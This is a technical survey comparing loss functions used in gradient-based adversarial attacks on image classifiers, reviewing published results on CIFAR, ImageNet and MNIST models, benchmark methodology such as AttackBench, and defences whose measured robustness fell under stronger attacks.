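One run of GAMA found more errors than five runs of APGD with DLR on all ten models. FAB came closest but took about six times as long. GAMA is a strong attack for the compute it uses, but the comparison has no column for the probability margin without the squared term. The attacks also used different optimisers for the same number of steps, because GAMA has its own starting rule and step schedule.

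A comparison of targeted versions comes closer to isolating the effect of the squared-error term. Sriramanan and colleagues compared an ordinary multi-targeted attack on the five highest-scoring wrong classes with a version of GAMA that used the same targets. GAMA's version was stronger on every model, by 0.14 to 0.35 points. This gap is about as large as the effect in the ablation, though differences in the starting point and step sizes may again explain part of it.

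Later work gives little reason to think the squared term does more than this. GAMA still performed poorly on the neural level-set model because the squared term, like the probability margin, is computed from softmax outputs. The Probability Margin Attack of Xie and colleagues uses the probability margin without a squared term. Its first stage alternates between the margin's two parts, the probabilities of the true class and the runner-up, and its second stage optimizes the whole margin.

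### Jitter and noise on the outputs

Jitter uses the distance from the one-hot label $t$, after rescaling the logits:

$$L_{\text{Jitter}} = \|\hat p - t + n\|_2, \qquad \hat p = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{z}{\max_i |z_i|}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant and $n$ is fresh Gaussian noise at every step. Once an image is misclassified, the attack divides this loss by the size of the perturbation and accepts a new perturbation only if it still causes an error. Schwinn and colleagues report that this makes the perturbations 2.85 times smaller on average without costing any successes. It doesn't affect robust accuracy at a fixed budget.

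Like MIFPE, Jitter rescales the logits to deal with values that are too large or too close together for softmax. MIFPE divides by the gap between the top two logits, while Jitter divides by the largest absolute logit, so adding the same constant to every logit changes Jitter's loss but not the model's probabilities.

The noise, by contrast, is meant to make one untargeted run try more wrong classes. Schwinn and colleagues attacked 17 robust CIFAR-10 models with APGD and found that the errors fell into a few pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs, or cars and trucks. They argue that untargeted attacks try too few wrong classes, and that targeting each class in turn finds more errors but takes a lot of computation. The pattern of errors alone is weak support for their argument, because an ideal attack on a model that confuses cats with dogs would also find mostly errors between those two classes.

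Noise on the probabilities can't diversify a cross-entropy attack. Cross-entropy uses only $p_y$, so noise on the other entries has no effect on it at all. Noise on $p_y$ changes the loss to $-\log(p_y + n_y)$, whose gradient is

$$-\frac{1}{p_y + n_y}\,\nabla p_y .$$

As long as $p_y + n_y$ is positive, the noise changes only the gradient's length, which a sign step ignores. The gradient of the Euclidean distance is different:

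$$\frac{1}{\|\hat p - t + n\|_2}\sum_i (\hat p_i - t_i + n_i)\,\nabla \hat p_i .$$

Here each class's weight has its own noise. In the running example, with $\alpha = 4$, the rescaled logits are again (4, 2, 1) and the probabilities (0.844, 0.114, 0.042). Without noise, the runner-up, class 2, gets 80% of the upward push on the logits. Noise of −0.1 on class 2 and +0.1 on class 3 reduces this to 59%, and reversing the signs raises it to 94%. The noise makes the attack favour different classes at different steps, without a separate run for each class.

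This argument depends on where the noise is added. Schwinn and colleagues describe it as noise on the logits, but their formula adds it after softmax. Noise on the logits would change the relative probabilities of the wrong classes, and therefore the direction of the cross-entropy gradient too.

### Jitter's ablation and its 19 models

Schwinn and colleagues tested the components one at a time on a defence by Jin and Rinard, using APGD.

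| Loss | Robust accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.34% | |
| Cross-entropy on rescaled logits | 18.29% | −34.05 |
| Distance to the label, rescaled logits | 18.13% | −0.16 |
| The same with noise | 7.54% | −10.59 |

Rescaling produced most of the gain. Replacing cross-entropy with the distance to the label added only 0.16 points, far less than either of the other two changes. The distance also contributed to the result in the last row, because the noise would have had no useful effect under cross-entropy. The ablation therefore supports the combination of the distance and the noise. It doesn't test noise with another multi-class loss, so a different way of varying the weights might have worked as well. The noise may also affect when APGD halves its step size, since that decision depends on the value of the loss.

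Jin and Rinard's model is an unusual one for an ablation because its logits lie close to zero and even its most confident prediction has a probability below 0.51. Rescaling therefore had far more to correct than usual. The noise mattered relatively more on a model by Ding and colleagues that makes unusually confident predictions. Without noise, Jitter left that model's accuracy more than three points higher than full Jitter did, and was no more effective than ordinary cross-entropy.

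The broader comparison covers 19 CIFAR-10 models at $\epsilon = 8/255$, with 100 steps of APGD for each loss. The table shows four models that Schwinn and colleagues singled out for irregular logits, confidence or gradients, followed by two of the others.

| Model's creators | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and colleagues | 19.12% | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
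| Jin and Rinard | 52.33% | 47.78% | 21.33% | 7.54% |
| Ding and colleagues | 50.13% | 51.07% | 51.29% | 47.85% |
| Pang and colleagues | 61.62% | 55.44% | 56.28% | 54.48% |
| Wong and colleagues | 45.83% | 45.95% | 47.05% | 44.49% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.73% | 60.61% | 60.88% | 60.08% |

Jitter found the most errors on all 19 models. Among the other three losses, the margin loss was strongest on 12 models, cross-entropy on four and DLR on three. Jitter beat the best of these three by 13.8 points on Jin and Rinard's model, by at most 2.3 points on any other, and by about half a point on the median model.

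Schwinn and colleagues tuned Jitter's noise level separately for each model. This favours Jitter, because the margin, cross-entropy and DLR losses have no such setting, and it matters more where Jitter leads by half a point than where it leads by 13.8 points. Jitter's wins on every model are still better evidence than the ablation alone, but they support the combination of rescaling, distance and tuned noise as a whole.

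A short literature search found no study that directly compares plain squared error with both cross-entropy and the margin on the same models. The larger comparisons omit squared error. For example, Croce and Hein compared cross-entropy, the margin and DLR on 43 models, and *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses the same three losses. The closest available evidence is the 0.16-point change in Jitter's ablation, on one unusual model with rescaled logits.

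### Attacking networks trained on squared error

A network can also be trained on squared error, and an attacker might naturally use the same loss against it. Saito and Roy (2018) did this in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*. They trained three versions of DenseNet, an image classifier: one on cross-entropy, one on the squared error of its softmax outputs, and one that replaced class labels with random codewords. The codeword network outputs 128 numbers between −1 and 1 and predicts the class whose codeword is nearest.

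The attack software used cross-entropy by default. Saito and Roy changed it to squared error for the two networks trained with squared error, to preserve the white-box assumption. But a white-box attacker may use any loss, and the training loss is not necessarily the strongest. Their results show that the squared-error attacks missed many errors. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under four attacks, all at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

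| Attack | Steps and step size | Cross-entropy network | Squared-error network | Codeword network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 1 × 0.1 | 19.3% | 66.6% | 60.4% |
| PGD | 40 × 0.01 | 4.1% | 60.8% | 83.9% |
| Momentum iterative | 10 × 0.06 | 4.1% | 50.9% | 59.3% |
| Basic iterative | 10 × 0.05 | 4.2% | 24.0% | 39.0% |

The basic iterative method is essentially PGD without a random start. On the cross-entropy network, the three multi-step attacks agree to within 0.1 points. On the squared-error network, they differ by up to 36.8 points, although the loss and the perturbation budget are the same. The squared-error network's true robust accuracy can't exceed 24.0%, so the 60.8% under PGD is mostly a failure of the attack. On the codeword network, 40 steps of PGD found fewer errors than a single larger step, which is another sign that PGD was searching poorly.

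Two attacks that use the logits did far better on the squared-error network. The Carlini-Wagner $\ell_2$ attack reduced accuracy to 3.9%, and DeepFool, which treats the decision boundaries as locally flat, reduced it to 6.1%. These figures aren't comparable with the table because both attacks look for a small perturbation without a fixed upper limit on its size, so the perturbations that caused these errors may be larger than 0.1.

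*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) gives a cleaner test of how softmax affects the Carlini-Wagner attack. On two small CIFAR-10 networks, the attack succeeded on every image when its objective used logits. When the objective used softmax outputs instead, success fell to 88.62% on one network and 93.41% on the other. The images it failed on had a cross-entropy loss of exactly zero, and so no useful gradient. Neither objective was squared error, but squared error on softmax outputs has the same weakness to a greater degree. Saito and Roy don't report zero gradients, so this weakness is a likely but not established explanation of their PGD results.

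The usual Carlini-Wagner objective assumes that each class has one output and that the largest output wins, but neither is true of the codeword network. Saito and Roy therefore wrote a version that compares distances to the codewords. In targeted attacks, it raised the success rate from 36.2% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.6% to 77.2% on MNIST. Attacking with the training loss was not enough, because the loss had to match the network's decision rule.

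Saito and Roy still conclude that their networks are more robust, since the tailored attack succeeds on every CIFAR-10 image against the cross-entropy network. They add that squared-error training gave the convolutional layers Lipschitz bounds up to three times smaller. Such a bound limits how fast a layer's output can change with its input. A smaller bound is weak evidence of robustness by itself, because dividing a network's logits by three would also lower its overall bound without changing which inputs are adversarial.

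*Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains why squared error can be a poor attack loss even without softmax. The paper's networks have unbounded outputs, and each class has a target vector $v$, with the targets spread as far apart as possible. If $v$ has length 1 and the network outputs $cv$, the squared error is $(c-1)^2$. An attack could raise this loss from nearly 0 to 4 by stretching the output to $3v$, while the prediction stayed correct. Moving the output to zero, where all classes tie, would raise the loss only to 1.

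Hu and colleagues tried attacking the angle between the output and the target instead, but this rarely beat PGD with cross-entropy, so they report the cross-entropy results. A Wide ResNet trained on squared error without adversarial training kept 23.16% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD at $\epsilon = 4/255$ but less than 0.1% under AutoAttack, so nearly all its apparent robustness at that budget came from the weakness of the PGD attack. The same network trained on cross-entropy had 0% accuracy under both attacks.

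Squared error has done better as a training loss when combined with adversarial training. Hu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 against PGD with three or seven steps and then ran AutoAttack at 8/255. With three PGD steps, robust accuracy was 40.46% for squared error and 37.08% for cross-entropy; with seven, it was 44.76% and 41.88%. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) also finds that squared error reduces robust overfitting, the tendency of robust accuracy on test images to fall late in adversarial training. The gain of about three points is much smaller than the gaps Saito and Roy measured, but it held under AutoAttack, which includes losses other than the one used in training.

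## Comparisons with the optimiser and budget held fixed

To measure the effect of a loss, a researcher has to run the same attack twice and change only the loss. GAMA, Jitter and the squared-error attacks mostly changed other things too, such as the starting point, the step schedule or the scale of the logits. A fair comparison of losses holds all of the following fixed:

- the models and the test images
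- the norm and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$
- the number of steps and restarts, and the way the attack picks its starting points
- the rule that sets the step size
- the test for success.

The last item is easy to overlook. An attack that crosses the decision boundary at step 60 and drifts back by step 100 counts as a success if the software checks every step, but as a failure if it checks only the final image. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) found in *AttackBench* that many implementations return the last image, which isn't necessarily the best one.

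When only the loss changes, using the same number of steps is a fair way to equalise computation. Cross-entropy, the margin, DLR, squared error and the probability margin all need one forward and one backward pass per step, and their differing arithmetic on the logits adds almost no computation.

No step-size rule is neutral between losses. A fixed step may suit one loss better than another, tuning the step for each loss favours the loss that is tuned most, and APGD adapts its step using the value of the loss itself. The best available approach is to repeat the comparison under several rules and check whether the ranking of the losses stays the same.

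### Targeted comparisons from 2017 and 2020

Carlini and Wagner compared seven objective functions in 2017. Their attack was targeted, and it looked for the smallest change that would produce the chosen class. Ozbulak and colleagues write its $\ell_2$ version as

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + \ell(x+\delta), \qquad \ell = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $t$ is now the target class and $\kappa$ is the lead at which the attack stops trying to push the target further ahead. This $\ell$ is the loss that Carlini and Wagner preferred in later work, and its untargeted counterpart is the margin loss, which many papers call the CW loss.

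The 2017 comparison is weak evidence about untargeted attacks at a fixed $\epsilon$ because its attacks were targeted and minimised distortion. When an attack minimises distortion, a good objective yields small changes, and the size of the loss matters because the attack adds it to a distance. Targeting also avoids the tiny cross-entropy gradient at the start of an untargeted attack on a confident model.

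Ozbulak and colleagues also studied targeted attacks, but they tried to equalise the amount of perturbation. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on a ResNet-50 and counted the iterations needed to change the prediction to the target class. In one version of the experiment, they multiplied every loss's gradient by the same constant, and in the other, they rescaled each step so that the absolute pixel changes added up to the same total. The table gives the mean number of iterations.

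| Source of the step | Same multiplier | Same total change |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy gradient | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of the cross-entropy gradient | 80 | 116 |
| Target's logit alone | 134 | 80 |
| Logit margin | 126 | 95 |

With equal changes, cross-entropy needed the fewest iterations of the four losses and the least total $\ell_2$ perturbation. The number of iterations varied widely between images (a standard deviation of 28 for cross-entropy and 52 for the margin loss), but with 1,000 images the difference in means is far too large to be chance. The margin loss was not quite the standard one, because Ozbulak and colleagues adjusted the weights on its two logits to hold the target's lead at $\kappa = 20$. With each loss, 250 iterations took between 5.6 and 5.8 seconds.

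The sign step went from fastest to slowest because of how the experiment measured step size. Let $g$ be the gradient, $d$ the number of pixel values and $s$ the total absolute change allowed per step. To a first approximation, a step along the raw gradient improves the loss by $s\|g\|_2^2/\|g\|_1$, and a sign step improves it by $s\|g\|_1/d$. Because $\|g\|_1^2 \le d\,\|g\|_2^2$, the sign step can never do better than the raw gradient step under this limit. An $\ell_\infty$ limit instead restricts the largest change to any one pixel value, and the sign step can then never do worse, so the experiment provides little evidence about $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

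The comparison between cross-entropy and the margin is harder to dismiss, because both losses used raw gradients. It shows that cross-entropy can be an efficient loss in targeted attacks on an ordinary network, but it doesn't measure how many images each loss could cause the network to misclassify within a fixed $\epsilon$.

### Forty-three models, three losses

Croce and Hein came closest to isolating the effect of the loss. They attacked 43 models that earlier papers had trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, most of them on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, using the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts. For each loss, they tried APGD and six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at each of three step sizes ($\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$).

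The table shows robust accuracy averaged over the models. The PGD row is for PGD with momentum and a step size of $\epsilon/4$, the variant that most often gave the lowest robust accuracy under each loss.

| Optimiser | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered the average by 4.4 percentage points under PGD and 4.5 under APGD. Replacing PGD with APGD lowered it by 0.8 points with cross-entropy, 1.0 with the margin loss and 1.9 with DLR. On these averages, changing the loss had more than twice the effect of changing the optimiser, and usually four or five times the effect.

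APGD's advantage was fairly consistent across models. It beat the best of the six PGD versions on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. Choosing the best of six versions favoured PGD, so this was a demanding test for APGD.

### How three models produce most of the gap

Three of the 43 models account for about three quarters of the 4.5-point average difference between cross-entropy and the margin loss under APGD. The last column gives each model's contribution to that average, which is its own gap divided by 43. The last row of that column gives the combined contribution of the other 40 models.

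| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin | Contribution in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 by Pang and colleagues | 85.6% | under 0.2% | 2.0 |
| Level-set CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues | 78.9% | about 40% | 0.9 |
| MNIST model by Taghanaki and colleagues | 23.8% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Mean of the other 40 | 53.3% | 52.2% | 1.1 |

Cross-entropy failed almost completely on one network, which alone adds two points to the average. Without these three models, the margin loss's advantage shrinks to about 1.2 points. On the same 40 models, APGD's advantage over PGD is about 1.0 point with either loss, so the loss and the optimiser matter about equally for them.

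On the median model, accuracy was about 0.4 points higher under the cross-entropy attack than under the margin attack. Cross-entropy gave the stronger attack on roughly a third of the models, including the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues and a network by Alayrac and colleagues, where it lowered accuracy by 1.3 points more than the margin loss did.

Both ways of averaging are valid, but they suit different purposes. The mean is the relevant average for testing a new defence of unknown quality, because a loss that fails badly on one model in twenty can make a worthless defence look excellent. Anyone ranking well-understood, adversarially trained models can expect a difference of about a point in either direction.

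The way models get into such a sample probably also biases the comparison against cross-entropy. Croce and Hein observe that most papers evaluated their defences using only PGD or weaker versions of it, and the usual PGD attack maximises cross-entropy. A defence that blocked attacks on cross-entropy but not on the margin would pass these tests and be published, while one with the opposite weakness would fail them and might never appear. The 43 models therefore represent published defences in 2020 reasonably well, but they may exaggerate cross-entropy's weakness on models in general.

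### DLR and the margin

Croce and Hein compared the best results for DLR and the margin loss on each model across all seven optimisers. The margin loss left the model with up to 21 points more accuracy than DLR did, and never beat DLR by more than about five points, so they call DLR the more stable choice. This conclusion needs a closer look because they invented DLR.

Under APGD, DLR's average was 0.93 points lower than the margin's. Five models from four papers supply more than all of that advantage.

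| Model | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | 51.6% | 49.0% |
| Zhang and Xu | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| Kim and Wang | 53.0% | 48.4% |
| Wang and Zhang, first model | 54.7% | 40.3% |
| Wang and Zhang, second model | 63.8% | 36.6% |

On the other 38 models, the margin did better by about 0.6 points on average. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of all five models in the table to between 26.9% and 36.7%, so DLR also missed many errors on them. DLR seems to be better than the margin for a handful of defences and slightly worse elsewhere. That gives some reason to include it in a fixed set of attacks, as AutoAttack does, but not to prefer it to the margin as a single loss.

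### When the step size changes the ranking

The same data can show whether the ranking of losses changes with step size. The next table gives results for PGD without momentum on two CIFAR-10 models: Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model and Wang and Zhang's first model.

| Model | Step size | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | $\epsilon/10$ | 44.93% | 45.98% | 46.49% |
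| | $\epsilon/4$ | 44.83% | 45.82% | 46.30% |
| | $2\epsilon$ | 46.46% | 47.47% | 48.13% |
| Wang and Zhang | $\epsilon/10$ | 61.92% | 59.93% | 61.40% |
| | $\epsilon/4$ | 60.61% | 58.42% | 53.79% |
| | $2\epsilon$ | 54.96% | 52.56% | 38.23% |

On the first model, the order is the same at every step size, with cross-entropy strongest and DLR weakest. On the second, the margin loss is strongest with small steps and DLR is hardly better than cross-entropy, but with large steps DLR beats the margin loss by 14 points.

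The step of $2\epsilon$ is as wide as the allowed region, so any pixel with a nonzero derivative moves to one of its two limits, and the attack only tries images at these extremes. This works badly on most models. Croce and Hein suggest that the defences where it works best have distorted the loss surface so much that ordinary gradient search fails, and that PGD with this step acts more like a random search with some guidance.

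This makes DLR's large lead hard to interpret. Under a fixed step, DLR and the margin loss take the same steps except for DLR's push on the third-placed class and any effect of rounding. That push probably helps the search reach different extreme images on this model, but the experiment can't confirm this because it didn't test DLR without the push.

A comparison that used only one step size would have missed this. When the ranking of losses changes with the optimiser, it is a mistake to attribute the result to the loss alone.

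### Smaller differences under the $\ell_2$ norm

Croce and Hein repeated the experiment on six models trained for $\ell_2$ robustness, five for CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 0.5$ and one for ImageNet at $\epsilon = 3$. Under APGD, average robust accuracy was 62.8% with cross-entropy, 62.9% with the margin and 63.1% with DLR. The losses differed by at most 0.6 points on any CIFAR-10 model and by at most 0.8 points (eight images) on the ImageNet model. Cross-entropy was the strongest loss on four of the five CIFAR-10 models.

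The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ averages differ in their models as well as their norm, because the six $\ell_2$ models include none of the badly broken defences that dominate the $\ell_\infty$ average. Comparing them therefore can't establish that the loss matters less under $\ell_2$. Two groups supplied CIFAR-10 models with the same architecture for both norms, which allows a rough check. The table shows how far cross-entropy led the margin loss on those models.

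| Source of the models | Lead under $\ell_\infty$ | Lead under $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | 0.42 points | 0.46 points |
| Ding and colleagues | 0.89 points | 0.35 points |

These gaps are all small, and one is slightly larger under $\ell_2$. Four numbers are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that the absence of broken defences explains much of the apparent difference between the norms.

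### Twenty-nine leading models

By November 2024, much stronger defences were available, and Xie and colleagues attacked the highest-ranked models on RobustBench: ten for CIFAR-10, eight for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and eleven for ImageNet. All were adversarially trained. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR models and 4/255 for ImageNet, and each attack ran for 100 steps. The next table averages the PGD results across models for each dataset.

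| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.55% | 68.58% | 68.64% | 68.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.14% | 38.21% | 38.36% | 37.74% |
| ImageNet | 56.66% | 55.63% | 56.25% | 54.28% |

Cross-entropy was on average the weakest of the four losses for every dataset, even though these models show none of the severe failures found in the 2020 collection. Over all 29 models, it trailed the margin loss by 1.9 points. The gap was 4.3 points on one CIFAR-100 model, where accuracy was 48.19% under cross-entropy and 43.90% under the margin loss.

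One model again skews the ImageNet average. On a defence that Xie and colleagues list as "Mixing", cross-entropy left 67.55% accuracy and the margin loss left 59.79%. Across the other ten ImageNet models, the average gap is less than 0.4 percentage points, and cross-entropy was slightly stronger than the margin loss on three of them. Cross-entropy was also stronger than DLR on eight of the eleven models.

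That near tie is surprising, since cross-entropy can spread its gradient thinly over 1,000 classes. If concentration were all that mattered, the margin loss should have its largest advantage on ImageNet. Either the trained networks give most of the wrong-class probability to a few classes, which makes cross-entropy more concentrated than the worst case suggests, or ignoring the other classes makes the margin loss less effective, or both.

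The probability margin was stronger than the other three losses on all 29 models, under both PGD and APGD. Xie and colleagues report an advantage of 0.03 to 1.56 points over the best of the three. Some of their printed differences don't match the accuracies beside them. Under PGD, the gains on two CIFAR-100 models are printed as 0.12 and 0.31 but should be 0.88 and 0.69. Recalculating changes the overall range only slightly, to 0.03 to 1.57 points.

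The average gain under PGD was 0.25 points on CIFAR-10, 0.47 on CIFAR-100 and 1.31 on ImageNet. The smallest gain, 0.03 points, would be three images in a test set of 10,000, and a different random start could reverse it. The ImageNet gains are much more convincing, since ten of the eleven exceed one point.

One of the accuracies is also probably a misprint. On one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy under the margin loss is 67.87% with PGD and 66.82% with APGD, a far larger change than on any other CIFAR-10 model. If the PGD figure should be 66.87%, the probability margin's gain on that model falls from 0.56 to 0.27 points.

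Excluding that figure and one similarly odd DLR result, switching from PGD to APGD in this experiment changed accuracy by at most 0.41 points with any of the four losses. On well-trained models, the choice of loss therefore mattered more than the choice between these two optimisers.

### A fifth loss in the same experiment

The table comparing the four losses omits MIFPE, Yu and Xu's loss that rescales the logits at every step. Xie and colleagues tested it with 100-step PGD on the same models, but they report the results in a separate table of complete attacks. Combining the two tables changes the ranking, because PGD with MIFPE left accuracy 0.30 to 0.77 points lower than PGD with the probability margin did on 28 of the 29 models.

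The exception is the ImageNet "Mixing" model, where MIFPE left 62.53% and the probability margin 59.20%. So the probability margin was the strongest of the four losses in the main comparison, but not the strongest that Xie and colleagues tested. This conclusion assumes that PGD used the same settings for both losses, which their description implies but doesn't state.

Both losses shift weight from many wrong classes to the runner-up as the attack nears the decision boundary. Under PGD, they ranked first and second of the five losses on 28 models. They beat cross-entropy, whose relative weights on the wrong classes don't depend on the true class's lead, and the margin loss, which always puts all its weight on the runner-up. This is the best evidence so far that the shift helps an attack, but it isn't proof, because the losses also differ in other ways. A cleaner test would vary only how quickly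 a single loss makes the shift.

MIFPE also shows why the optimiser has to be reported with each result. Its value is a poor measure of progress for APGD, and on all ten CIFAR-10 models, MIFPE was weaker with APGD than with plain PGD, by 0.05 to 1.47 points. Cross-entropy was stronger with APGD on nine of them and unchanged on the tenth. On ImageNet, MIFPE's results were nearly the same with both optimisers.

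### The sample and the sponsor

The 2024 models come from a leaderboard that ranks defences by AutoAttack. On most models, AutoAttack's strongest component is a targeted DLR attack, so a model ranks highly partly by resisting attacks that resemble DLR and the margin. This could make a new loss that AutoAttack doesn't use look slightly better than it is. The bias is probably small because these defences are robust by any measure, but a random sample of adversarially trained models would avoid it.

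Almost every large comparison of losses was also run by researchers introducing one of them. DLR had the best APGD average in Croce and Hein's experiment, the probability margin did best in Xie and colleagues' main table, and Jitter did best on all 19 models that Schwinn and colleagues tested. This can happen without cheating, because researchers tend to develop a loss on models like the ones they later report, notice when their own method has a bad setting, and drop ideas that don't win.

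Results for a loss are therefore stronger evidence when they come from somebody else's paper. DLR is the clearest case, because Xie and colleagues had no stake in whether it beat the margin loss. Under PGD, the margin loss was stronger than DLR on 28 of their 29 models, and the one exception is the probable misprint. This agrees with the results on the 38 less unusual models from 2020. The margin loss's lead over cross-entropy also has fairly independent support, since neither paper proposed either loss. MIFPE's strong results deserve extra weight too, because they came from a paper promoting a rival.

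### Benchmarks at equal cost

A shared benchmark can reduce this problem by running all attacks under the same rules. AttackBench, built by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, compares 20 attacks in 102 implementations, with more than 800 configurations. It wraps each model in code that counts every forward and backward pass and stops the attack when it exceeds its limit on passes. The wrapper also keeps the best adversarial example found, so an attack isn't penalised for returning a worse one at the end.

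This accounting matters more for whole attacks than for single losses because some attacks, as Cinà and colleagues point out, run restarts or search for good settings within a single iteration. Carlini and Wagner's original attack includes such a search.

AttackBench doesn't score attacks at a single $\epsilon$. It plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget and measures the area under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. For comparison, it builds a best-known curve by taking, for each image, the smallest successful perturbation that any tested attack found. An attack's score on one model, its local optimality, is

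$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^*},$$

where $\rho$ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, $\epsilon_0$ is the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero, and $A$ and $A^*$ are the areas under the attack's curve and the best-known curve up to $\epsilon_0$. A score of 1 means that the attack matched the best-known result everywhere, and 0 means that it found nothing.

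For example, suppose a model has 80% clean accuracy and the best-known curve falls in a straight line to zero at $\epsilon_0 = 10$. Then $\rho\,\epsilon_0 = 8$ and $A^* = 4$. If an attack's curve falls in a straight line to 20% at the same $\epsilon_0$, then $A = 5$ and its score is $(8-5)/(8-4) = 0.75$. The attack's global optimality is the average of its scores over all the models.

The measure removes the arbitrary choice of $\epsilon$, but a loss that finds the most errors at 8/255 could score lower than a loss that does better at small budgets. The best-known curve also comes from the attacks under test, so if they all miss the same adversarial examples, an attack can score 1 and still be far from the true minimum.

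In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that only a few attacks consistently came close to the best-known curve on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. These included APGD, σ-zero, DDN and PDPGD. APGD took more computation than PDPGD, especially on ImageNet.

Cinà and colleagues found that the same attack can perform very differently from one library to another. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in AdvLib and 26% in ART. They say that gaps like this often come from small details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss, but they don't separate those causes, so the 65-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the loss alone. If a comparison of losses takes its attacks from different libraries, a difference in the software could be much larger than the one or two points that usually separate the losses.

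AttackBench ranks complete attacks, most of which differ in several ways besides the loss. Researchers could use the same benchmark to rank losses by running a single implementation of PGD or APGD with each loss and keeping everything else fixed. Ideally, they would have no loss of their own to promote and would report results for each model separately, so that readers could see whether one broken defence accounted for most of the difference in the average.

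## Published defences whose measured robustness depended on the loss

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one built after a defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. Replacing the loss is a common way to adapt an attack, and several published defences lost much of their measured robustness when researchers did this. Such a case proves that the original attack missed adversarial examples, but it can't show how often a loss fails. Researchers choose which defences to re-examine, often because a result looks too good, and attempts that break nothing are less likely to be published. Most re-evaluations also changed something besides the loss, so the whole drop in robustness can't be attributed to the loss.

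### Logit pairing

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained classifiers to give similar logits to paired images. Adversarial logit pairing pairs an image with an attacked copy of it, while clean logit pairing uses two unaltered images. A related method, logit squeezing, penalises large logits. They reported that adversarial logit pairing raised ImageNet accuracy under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%.

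In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) broke the two methods that need less computation by varying only PGD's step size, number of steps and restarts. They did not need to change the loss, even though these methods act directly on the logits. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images at $\epsilon = 76.5/255$, with step sizes on the 0–255 scale.

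| Step size | Steps | Runs | Clean logit pairing | Logit squeezing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.55 | 40 | 1 | 62.4% | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| 50 | 200 | 1 | 29.1% | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| 50 | 200 | 10,000 | 4.1% | 5.0% | 88.0% |

For logit squeezing, the larger step and longer run together lowered measured robustness by 31.6 points, and the extra runs lowered it by another 34.0. The last attack takes two million steps per image, compared with 40 for the first.

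Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the final loss of all 10,000 runs on individual images. For some images, only a few starting points led to a cross-entropy above 2.30, which guarantees an error when there are ten classes. PGD had trouble reaching such high losses on those images because of lower local maxima nearby.

A margin loss might still have found the errors with fewer runs. A model trained with logit squeezing would be a good test of this, because cross-entropy spreads its gradient most evenly across the wrong classes when the logits are small. Without that test, the logit pairing results show the effect of computation and step size but give no evidence that the choice of loss mattered.

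On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 16/255$, adversarial logit pairing kept 10.7% accuracy after 100 restarts, compared with 7.3% for the better of two adversarially trained models. But on Tiny ImageNet, the accuracy of a model that Kannan and colleagues had released fell from 31.8% to 3.6% under longer targeted attacks.

### Fitting the objective to the defence

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-evaluated 13 defences from leading conferences and lowered the accuracy of all of them, even though most of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. It recommends an objective that is easy to optimise, which often means targeting each wrong class separately, and a consistent loss, meaning one whose higher values always give a stronger attack. Cross-entropy is inconsistent over the range of values where the loss doesn't determine whether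 an input is misclassified, but some of the losses that defenders wrote for their own evaluations were more seriously inconsistent.

A defence by Yin and colleagues has one detector per class. It predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the input if that score is too low. Yin and colleagues attacked it by maximising the highest score among the wrong classes. If the scores are (5, 3, 1) and class 1 is correct, raising them all by 2 increases this loss from 3 to 5 without changing the prediction.

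Tramèr and colleagues instead maximised the target class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. Once the target class was ahead, they maximised that class's score alone so that the defence wouldn't reject the input. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean inputs, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. The new attack also ran 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes, so part of the drop may come from the extra runs.

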